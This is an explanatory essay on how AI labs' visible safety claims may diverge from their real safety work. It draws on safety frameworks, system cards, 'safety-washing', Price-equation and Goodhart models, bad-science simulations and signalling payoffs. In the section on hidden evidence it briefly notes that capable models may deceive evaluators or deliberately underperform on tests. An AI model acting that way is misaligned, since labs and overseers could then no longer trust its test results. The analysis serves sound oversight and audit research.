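# Displayed and actual safety practices in the competition among AI labs

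## What is the difference between displayed and actual safety, and why is one easier to see?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish a lot about safety. Many of the large ones have a safety framework, a public policy that names dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each one triggers. Anyone can read these policies, but few people outside a lab can learn whether its staff ran the promised tests well or whether a bad result could have stopped a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, outside assessments of whether labs comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audit exists.

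A lab's safety display is what outsiders can readily see of its safety, such as statements, published policies, reports, memberships, and branding. Its substance is what the lab does that changes the risk its systems pose, whether or not outsiders can see it. A lab can have plenty of both, and a published test method may be both, since it may help other labs test better. But someone who sees only the left-hand column below learns little about the middle one.

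| Display | Substance | What keeps outsiders from checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published policy on when to hold a model back | A release that the lab actually blocked | A model that never ships leaves nothing to inspect unless the lab talks about it |
| A named safety team | The team's computing budget | Labs mostly keep the division of their computing power private |
| A pledge to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Weights that a capable thief fails to steal | A detailed account of the defences would help the thief |
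| A report of test results | Tests hard enough to bring out what the model can do | Readers rarely learn the exact test conditions, or what the lab left out |

There is some evidence of a gap between displayed and actual safety in how labs secure model weights. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can at least look for a watermark, so this pattern fits the idea that labs follow through where people can see them. It fits about as well with the explanation that researchers find less evidence of security work because labs keep it secret.

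### Safety frameworks and system cards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who all worked at the AI risk management ratings organisation SaferAI, describes what a good framework would contain. The core is a set of if-then rules. The lab picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of whether it can help a novice work towards a biological weapon, and sets a threshold in advance. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab has to show that its safeguards meet a matching standard. If they don't, the lab pauses development or deployment until they do. The framework should also explain how the lab looks for new risks, how much risk it will accept and who decides.

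Real frameworks are looser. Stelling and colleagues read twelve companies' policies, most of which use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps like a pause, and a reader cannot tell who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Even after studying such a policy closely, a reader might be unable to predict what the lab would do about a dangerous result.

A system card (some labs call it a model card) is a lab's published report on one model, covering the tests it ran, how the model behaved, and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both new in November 2026, have one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Because the card describes a particular model at one point in time, it is the natural place to look for signs that a lab has kept to the standing commitments in its framework. But the lab writes both documents. System cards often include findings from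 outside testers, who sometimes had non-public access, and those findings deserve more weight.

Outsiders can easily see when a lab fails to publish something it promised. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Careless tests behind a published card would have been much harder to spot. Stelling and colleagues admit that their own scores may therefore underrate a lab that does careful work but writes little about it, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They add that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

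### What each audience can observe

A lab depends on investors, staff, customers and governments, whose choices help it grow or shrink. These audiences differ a good deal in what they can observe, which is a separate question from what they reward.

Anthropic's prospectus opens its list of risks with the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. Investors can read this warning and see that the company acknowledges the danger, but they learn little from it about how well the company contains that danger.

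Customers can try the product, read the system card and consult outside evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI labs, points out that most of those evaluations rely on public information and public products. The public information rarely covers the exact test conditions, whether the conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the lab softened or withheld bad findings.

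Staff are unusual because they see a lab first from outside and then from inside. A job candidate sees roughly what a customer sees, plus the lab's research papers and whatever friends who work there are willing to say. An employee may find out within months whether the safety team can get computing time, but only after taking the job, and confidentiality may keep them from telling the next candidate.

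Governments can get closer than any other outsider to seeing a lab's actual safety practices. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Governments also get information through laws in the EU and California, but both sets of rules start from a document that the lab itself wrote. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation.

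Much of the evidence about a lab's actual safety is hidden from outsiders. Brundage and colleagues say auditors would need to interview staff and have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and information on how computing power is allocated. They accept that labs have good reasons to keep some of this private. For example, it would be dangerous to publish a full account of how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon.

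They also expect non-public information to matter more over time. Labs may use some dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them. As criminals and states misuse AI, labs may publish less about its weaknesses. Systems with many interacting models are harder to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive or deliberately do badly on a test, in which case even the lab can be wrong about its actual safety.

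### The labs founded for safety

The gap between displayed and actual safety matters most for labs that have made safety part of their identity. A safety-founded lab is an AI company whose founders gave safety as a main reason for starting it. Three well-known labs fit that description, though one fits a little loosely.

OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit, fits only loosely. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) called it hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and said the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The statement does not use the word "safety", though it once used "safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. In that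 copy, OpenAI hopes AI will spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". As of June 2026, the sentence on OpenAI's own page ends at "possible".

One missing adverb is weak evidence about anything a lab does, but it shows how easily display can change, in either direction. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found no use of "safe" or related words in 2015, 13 in 2016 and 687 in 2024. (Their count includes "safely", so the zero for 2015 suggests that the word was already gone from the page when they collected it.) These raw totals measure only display, and some of the rise must come from OpenAI publishing more.

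OpenAI is now a major commercial developer, though it had still not listed on the stock market as of late November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Anthropic says it was founded at the beginning of 2021. Its founders were Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) described itself in its first funding announcement as "an AI safety and research company" and promised to spend the money on research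 towards "steerable, interpretable, and robust" AI systems. On 19 November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to list its shares. It sold 980 million of them at $83 each, a record offering, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Superintelligence here means AI that is smarter than humans. In its founding statement, the company names "one goal and one product" and says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressures. It also plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By August 2026 it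 had raised $7 billion and may have been close to showing a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A month earlier it had gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Until a product appears, the public has very little besides the founding statement to help it judge whether safety is in fact ahead.

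AI labs can give rise to new labs, as OpenAI did with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The founders of each said publicly that safety was its purpose.

### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting an organisation or its work as safer than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post's AI example is a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".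 Scholl was probably not the first to use the term, since a commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

Scholl did not think that washing requires bad faith. Hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse towels, and Scholl guessed that the signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people behind them earnestly care. Scholl also suspected that hotels would care less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper, so the same sign can come from both sincere concern and a wish to save money.

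A longer post, *Beware safety-washing*, followed in January 2023 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It lists ways a company can safety-wash, such as choosing whichever approach to safety suits it best, or building a safety team and featuring it in the media while giving it little power. A footnote cites a classification from an article about AI ethics, in which some people engage in washing out of ignorance, some because their good motives have slipped, and others through spin or brazen lying. The post also describes a "thwarted incentive": a company that wins approval with a safety label has less reason to do the work the label implies.

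One reader objected that outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word "safetywashing" could be used to attack anyone with a different view. Scholl agreed that this was a danger. The objection is a good one where people disagree about whether a line of research will ever reduce risk. It applies less to the examples in the table above, because whether a lab blocked a release, or gave its safety team the promised computing power, is a matter of fact regardless of who is right about the research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper that shares Scholl's title, later used the word more narrowly to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

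### Lying, drifting and being selected

Complaints about safety-washing often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The simplest accusation is that labs lie, meaning that someone at the lab knows a public statement is false. Internal documents or witnesses could settle that. A milder charge is that labs drift. People mean what they write, but under pressure from deadlines and rivals, they follow the policy less strictly or the lab rewrites it. Testing for drift means comparing a lab with its own past, and anyone doing so has to judge changes like Anthropic's new version of its framework in February 2026.

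The claim is that market competition favours labs that look safe over labs that are safe. This could be true even if no lab lied or let its practices drift. Suppose two labs publish the same safety framework in good faith. One assigns twenty engineers to the tests and delays a model by four months. The other assigns three, believing that is enough, and ships on time. If investors, job candidates, customers and governments see two identical frameworks, the quicker lab gets the revenue while the careful one pays for the extra engineers and the delay.

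Brundage and colleagues make this argument in economic terms. Without credible audits, they write, AI markets are prone to adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones and the good sellers lose out because their costs are higher. Responsible developers pay more for safety, while "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense". Brundage and colleagues are arguing for a proposal and do not measure the AI market, and some of the nearly fifty authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. The argument could fail if, for instance, careful labs also build more reliable products, or if enough of the audience can tell displayed safety from actual safety. But it does not depend on what founders intended, so it applies to sincere labs too.

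## How can selection for looking safe leave labs less safe?

Suppose the two labs with identical frameworks each hold half the market, and the careful one has twenty engineers on safety tests while the quick one has three. The average number of such engineers, weighted by market share, is then 11.5. A year later the quick lab has 55% of the market, and the average has fallen to 10.65, although neither lab has moved anyone. If the careful lab has also moved five of these engineers to product work, the average is 8.4.

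### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later took up evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two kinds of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a lab, such as the number of engineers assigned to safety tests, and Δz̄ is the change in its average across all labs. A lab's relative growth, w, is its share of the industry at the end of the period divided by its share at the start, so a lab that grows at the same rate as the industry has w = 1.

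Cov(w, z), which Gardner calls the selection term, is the covariance of growth and the trait. It is positive if labs with more of the trait tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. E(w Δz) is the average change within labs, with more weight on the labs that grew. Gardner calls it the transmission term because in biology it covers differences between parents and their offspring.

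The average changes partly because some labs outgrow others (selection) and partly because the labs themselves change (transmission). In the example, selection lowers the average by 0.85 and transmission lowers it by another 2.25.

The equation doesn't require births or deaths. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) applies it to incomes in Illinois neighbourhoods, which grow and shrink, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to online communities. For AI labs, one could weight the average by revenue or computing power. Either average would be a crude guide to danger, because one reckless lab with a small share could still do enormous harm.

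The equation is true by definition, so some biologists have called it empty. Van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that. The equation can't predict which labs will grow, but it shows what to measure to find out whether selection is making labs safer.

### Two traits at once

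Now give each lab two traits, display (d) and substance (s). Scale both so that the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, which makes a score of 1 one standard deviation above average. Suppose that relative growth is:

w = 1 + 0.2d − 0.1s

Labs grow faster when they display more safety, because audiences reward it, and more slowly when they do more actual safety work, because that work costs money and takes time. The numbers are invented for illustration.

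If we ignore changes inside labs for now, the change in mean substance is Cov(w, s). The constant 1 adds nothing, 0.2d adds 0.2 times the covariance of display and substance, and −0.1s subtracts 0.1 times the variance of substance. Because both variances are 1, the covariance of the two traits is their correlation, r, so mean substance changes by 0.2r − 0.1 per round. The same steps give a change in mean display of 0.2 − 0.1r.

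| Correlation of display and substance (r) | Change in mean display | Change in mean substance | Change in mean substance if audiences also reward it directly by 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The break-even point is r = 0.5, the penalty for substance divided by the reward for display. Above it, substance rises even though it slows growth, because it tends to accompany display. *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* explains that biologists who study wild populations estimate the selection acting directly on a trait separately from the total selection on it, which includes the effects of correlated traits. In this example, direct selection on substance is always −0.1, but total selection can be positive or negative, depending on r.

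Mean display rises in every row, and it rises fastest where its link with substance is weakest. So an observer who sees only longer frameworks and more safety pages can't tell whether the labs are getting safer.

A modest direct reward for substance greatly lowers the break-even correlation. If some customers recognise careful work and pay for it, adding 0.05s to growth, the net growth lost per unit of substance falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the break-even correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubling the reward for display to 0.4 would also lower the break-even to 0.25, so a stronger preference for labs that look safe would help if r stayed the same. But a larger reward for display also gives careless labs more reason to produce it. How high r can stay depends largely on how easily they can do so, which is a question for signalling theory.

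Multiplying these changes by ten would not give a sound ten-round forecast, because the labs have different shares after one round, so the variances and r may have changed too. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the general form of the equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds. Price himself grew disappointed with his equation. In 1973 he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. The formula 0.2r − 0.1 has this problem because it mixes the pressures on labs (0.2 and 0.1) with a property of the existing labs (r).

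### Picking the best-looking lab

Suppose a single buyer, such as a government agency, wants a safe supplier and picks the lab with the best display. If display and substance are related roughly linearly, and both are measured in standard deviations from average, the lab's expected substance is its display times their correlation, r. A lab two standard deviations above average in display would be expected to be 1.4 above average in substance at r = 0.7, but only 0.6 at r = 0.3.

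This shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to steer behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. This one is regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. The paper gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best. A buyer who knows r can correct for this by discounting the display accordingly, but one who can't observe substance will have trouble estimating r.

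If apparent safety differed from actual safety only by random noise, labs that looked safer would still be safer on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, models a measure as the true value plus independent noise. If the true value follows a bell curve, and the noise either does too or stays within narrow bounds, the expected true value always rises with the measure. In the study's experiments, however, true quality eventually fell while the measure kept rising, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the result.

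One possible reason is that a few labs look much safer than they are, and the lab that looks safest is likely to be one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme gaps occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. This matters for labs because those with the weakest safety practices may have the most reason to improve how safe they look.

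Even without such extremes, the industry can become less safe while buyers choose sensibly. At r = 0.3, buyers who favour safer-looking labs do better than buyers who choose at random. In the worked example, this preference adds 0.06 to mean substance, but the cost of safety work subtracts 0.10, because among labs that look equally safe, the cheaper ones grow faster. As long as r is above zero, rewarding display does not by itself make labs less safe. They become less safe when safety work is expensive and the reward for display goes to too many labs that haven't done it.

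### Effort moves to what outsiders can see

The argument so far assumes that labs don't respond to being selected for looking safe. They probably would, and their response belongs in the transmission term. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a model of it. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Giving more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The paper illustrates this with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the tests.

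In the simplest case, an hour on either task is equally demanding for the agent. An agent who cares about pay puts each extra hour where it earns most. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing because nobody can measure it, the agent spends all their hours on the bonus task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Without that bonus, the builder has no reason not to divide their time as the owner prefers.

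The proof requires a builder who will do some work without a bonus. This describes sincere labs fairly well, since people who join a lab founded on safety would presumably do a good deal of safety work for its own sake. In the model, a bonus for the measurable task draws even this builder away from the other one. A safety team with two weeks left before a launch could similarly spend both on the system card, because customers will read it, and give up a search for failures that nobody outside the lab would have known about.

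An owner who understands the problem can drop the bonus. No single party can do this for an AI lab, because investors, job candidates, customers and governments each reward what they can see, and none of them controls all of the lab's incentives.

In the worked example, suppose this pull lowers every lab's substance by 0.05 per round. At r = 0.7, selection adds 0.04 and transmission subtracts 0.05, so mean substance falls by 0.01 even though selection favours it. The correlation would probably also weaken, because the labs that shift the most effort gain display while losing substance.

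A lab can sometimes look safer without diverting effort from safety. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability across the chat models they studied. A lab can improve such a score by training a more capable model, with no extra safety work.

Rewarding the visible task can also help the hidden one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for a bonus is stronger when work on one task makes the other easier. A lab that has promised to publish test results has to run some tests, and the equipment it builds for them may also make unpublished tests easier to run. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab could do this by separating the people who write its public reports from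 the people who look for dangerous behaviour, though both groups would still compete for the same budget.

### Falling rigour without cheating

Scientific research has a similar problem, because universities can count a scientist's papers much more easily than they can judge the work behind them. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 research laboratories to study the consequences. The version most relevant to AI labs works as follows.

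1. Each laboratory has a level of effort between 1 and 100, and all of them start at 75. At that level a laboratory begins a study in about 63% of time steps and wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. At the minimum, it begins one in every time step and wrongly confirms 67% of them.
2. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones, and each publication earns the laboratory a point.
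3. After each time step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten and picks the one with the most points as the parent of a new laboratory.
4. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change up or down.

By these formulas, a laboratory at minimum effort publishes nearly nine times as many new findings as one with an effort of 75. About 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% for the more careful laboratory. Over a million time steps, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature. This happened because careless laboratories left more descendants, even though no laboratory in the simulation cheated or changed its methods to win points.

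Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, with laboratories repeating one another's published studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort fell more slowly, but it reached its minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

A simpler version of the simulation, with no inheritance, helps explain why. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones, but the highest scorers were careless laboratories that had escaped being caught. Since the best of ten reproduces, those few lucky laboratories matter more than the average. This result is worrying for AI if investors and customers crowd towards one or two leading labs, because a check that catches most careless labs might still leave a lucky one in the lead.

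Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report a new version of the simulation, which Kohrt programmed from the written description without consulting the original authors until later. It matched four of the five figures of results. The fifth differed because a coding error in the original had stopped a laboratory's tendency to replicate from affecting its success. In the corrected version, replication first surges to nearly 100% of studies, because journals in the model accept every replication, whatever the result. But selection favours quick, low-effort replications, so effort still falls. Once it has fallen far enough, careless new research becomes more successful than replication, and replication declines again. Replication was supposed to catch careless work, but it became another way for careless laboratories to succeed. AI labs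 might likewise run quick, low-effort safety evaluations if audiences reward them for the number they publish.

Evidence from real science is weaker than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. For small effects, power averaged just 0.24 and showed no sign of rising, despite decades of complaints. But it showed no clear fall either, so the data fit the survival of poor methods better than they fit a steady decline. Smaldino and McElreath also say that plenty of good science continues, partly because careers rarely depend on publication counts alone.

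Later simulations tested remedies. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs*, reproduced the decline and tested whether random audits could prevent it. They concluded that audits might be an affordable way to improve quality. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, found that changes to publishing and funding could also impede the decline.

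### When careful work wins

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reached a more hopeful result by changing what effort does. In the original simulation, laboratories choose hypotheses at random. Stewart and Plotkin also let laboratories put effort into choosing them, by reading earlier work and developing theory. A careful laboratory is then more likely to test true hypotheses, which are more likely to give publishable results. Effort still slows the work, but it now also leads to some publications.

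The simulation covered three settings, all without replication. Effort collapsed when every new hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true, and also when every one had a 25% chance. But when laboratories could raise the chance from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort rose and false positives became rare. Good hypotheses that were available to every laboratory regardless of effort did not protect careful work, because careless laboratories benefited from them just as much.

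The careless outcome never disappeared, however. Stewart and Plotkin's analysis shows two stable states, and a field's starting point decides which one it reaches. In a careful field, a laboratory that slackens a little publishes less because it picks worse hypotheses while still testing them strictly. In a field at minimum effort, a laboratory that tries slightly harder also publishes less. Replication alone could not make a careless field careful, as Smaldino and McElreath had found, but replication combined with theory sometimes could. In one setting, effort collapsed without replication and rose when laboratories spent a tenth of their studies on it.

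The equivalent for AI would be safety work that also improves something audiences already pay for. If thorough testing makes a model more reliable and customers notice, the cost of 0.1 in the worked example shrinks and may even become a gain. Substance could then rise even if display gave outsiders no information. Free public safety tools would be useful but might not have this effect, because they help careless and careful labs alike. In an industry where testing was already poor, the first lab to improve a little might gain nothing.

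Reliability and safety plausibly go together this closely for everyday failures, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's files. But they may not for rare dangers that no customer encounters, such as help with a biological weapon, or for risks from models that a lab uses only internally.

### How well evolution fits AI labs

These simulations use 100 labs and up to a million time steps, but the review of safety frameworks described earlier covered only twelve companies, and OpenAI, the oldest of the three labs founded on safety concerns, is eleven years old. With so few labs, one unusually secretive or boastful company could move r across the break-even point. A single hit product could also make a company's safety practices look like the cause of its growth.

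*A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) shows that selection can still have an effect in a small group, despite the influence of chance. The original equation is exact only once everyone's growth is known, so Rice derived a version for growth that is still uncertain. In one example, individuals of one type leave either no descendants or one, and those of the other type leave either one or two. In a very large population split evenly between them, the average trait moves by 6/24 towards the more fertile type. With one individual of each type, the expected move is 7/24, but the outcome varies a lot. A quarter of the time nothing changes, and half of the time the less fertile type vanishes.

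Rice also finds that small populations tend to move towards types whose growth varies little. That would help careful labs if carelessness makes a lab's growth more variable. These populations also tend to move towards types with a small chance of enormous growth, which might help labs that gamble.

A bigger difference is that companies adapt much more than they close. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) breaks down productivity growth among Chinese state-owned firms between 1999 and 2008 much as the Price equation would. Changes within surviving firms accounted for about three-quarters of the rise in capital productivity and 61% of the rise in labour productivity. New entrants to the group supplied most of the rest. The exit of overstaffed plants contributed 11% of the rise in labour productivity, while exits slightly reduced the rise in capital productivity. Chinese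 state-owned firms are a distant comparison for AI labs, but if labs change in a similar way, the transmission term matters more than the selection term, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of shifting effort is a better guide than a simulation in which many firms close.

The boundary between the two terms also depends on what counts as a unit. In the study of Illinois incomes, neighbourhoods sit inside communities, which sit inside counties, and a change within a county is partly selection among its communities. Similarly, a change within a lab may be partly selection among its teams. If managers give more staff and computing power to teams with visible results, a team that works on hidden risks may shrink without anyone deciding that its work is unimportant.

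The analogy is weakest on inheritance. In Smaldino and McElreath's account, methods spread when students start their own laboratories or when other scientists imitate successful ones. AI labs have spin-offs too, such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But those two were founded with a declared purpose, while a new laboratory in the simulation differs from its parent by a small random change. People who leave a lab to do things differently can restore careful practices that selection had eroded. They are then judged by the same audiences as everyone else, and their imitators may be too. Those imitators can copy a published policy more easily than the work behind it.

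## When does a safety signal tell the truth?

Employers have much the same problem with job applicants as investors and customers have with AI labs. They want to hire able people, but ability is hard to see in an interview and anyone can claim to have it. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a qualification can solve this problem even if earning it teaches nothing useful.

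His simplest example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the abler worker, who finds studying easier, 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose they require 1.5 units. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. The abler worker spends 0.75 for the same raise and comes out ahead. Employers then find that educated workers are worth 2, so they have no reason to change their policy.

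Economists call this a separating outcome, because the two kinds of worker send different signals. It can last if the requirement is between 1 and 2 units. At 0.8 units both kinds would study, so employers would learn nothing from the qualification and would stop paying extra for it. In a pooling outcome, everyone sends the same signal.

The course works as a signal because it costs the less able worker twice as much as the more able one. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it, and if it cost everyone 1.5, nobody would. Raising the cost of a signal makes it more reliable only if the cost is higher for senders who lack the quality it is meant to show.

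Biologists describe a similar kind of signal, called a handicap, which only an animal in good condition can bear the burden of, such as a peacock's tail. They distinguish handicaps from signals that an animal in poor condition can't produce at all. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives the example of Thomson's gazelles, which jump high when they see a predator. A slow gazelle can't do this convincingly. Some harmless frogs, by contrast, have the bright colours of poisonous ones, so predators learn less from the colours.

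The distinction between signals that are costly and signals that are hard to fake isn't sharp. Jumping takes energy, but a gazelle needs strong legs to escape anyway, so the display adds little burden. Rosenstock concludes that the two descriptions are different ways of looking at the same thing. Detailed test results are a little like the gazelle's jump, since a lab that has done the tests already has the results. A published policy is closer to the frog's colours.

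### When it pays to fake a safety framework

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab gains 10 if audiences believe it is safe, and that they believe this of any lab with a published framework. Publishing a framework reduces the lab's payoff by 1, and doing the safety work behind it reduces the payoff by another 5. A lab that publishes without doing the work has a probability p of being exposed by outsiders, in which case it loses 40 but keeps the 10 it has already gained.

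| What the lab does | Gain | Cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes and does the work | 10 | 1 + 5 | 4 |
| Publishes without doing the work | 10 | 1 + 40p | 9 − 40p |

If exposure is impossible, faking earns 9, more than twice as much as honesty. The two earn the same at p = 0.125, and above that honesty earns more. But faking remains better than silence until p reaches 0.225, which matters if some labs find safety harder than others. A lab for which the work would cost 12 would lose 3 by being honest, so it fakes when p is below 0.225 and stays silent when p is above that. An audience can therefore trust every framework it reads only when p is above 0.225.

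Suppose publishing costs 4 instead of 1, perhaps because audiences have come to expect a much longer document. An honest lab earns 1 and a faking lab earns 6 − 40p, so they still earn the same amount at p = 0.125. If publishing costs 6, honest labs lose 1 and stop publishing, but faking labs still profit if p is below 0.1, so the only labs that still publish frameworks are ones that don't follow them.

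Exposure helps honest labs because it usually happens to labs that are faking. If outsiders also wrongly accuse careful labs 5% of the time, with the same loss of 40, the net gain from honesty is only 2, and p has to exceed 0.175 before honesty beats faking. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a careful lab gains nothing by publishing. A check therefore has to distinguish careful labs from those that are faking.

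Audiences may also grow suspicious if they learn that half of all frameworks are fake. If a framework is then worth only 5 to a lab, honest labs lose 1 and drop out, while labs with fake frameworks still earn 4 − 40p. Brundage and colleagues worry about this adverse selection.

At p = 0.2, faking earns 1 on average and honesty earns 4, so a lab that maximizes its average payoff would be honest. But four out of five fakes escape and earn 9 each, so the most successful lab may well be one that faked and got lucky, much like the top scorers in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

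The threat of exposure also works only on labs that know they are faking. The quick lab described earlier assigned three engineers to its safety tests because it sincerely believed three were enough. It would put its own chance of exposure close to zero, however high p really was, and see no reason to hire more. Actual exposure could still correct its mistake.

### Tied hands and other costly signals

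*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies ideas like these to governments and companies that want others to believe their promises about AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial harm if the sender backs down, and it describes four kinds.

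Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four kinds of signal to ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They sort the signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. The examples below are CSET's.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the bill? | Example |
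| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, a sender who keeps it pays nothing | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can recover some of the money | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

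In the worked example, the 1 that a lab spends on publishing is a sunk cost, and the 40 that it loses if exposed comes from tying its hands. The 40 provides nearly all of the signal's credibility. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals, so it would spend at least as much on doing so. Installment costs have the same weakness. The argument also applies to labs, because a lab that fakes safety gets the same 10 from its audiences as an honest lab and saves 5 on safety work.

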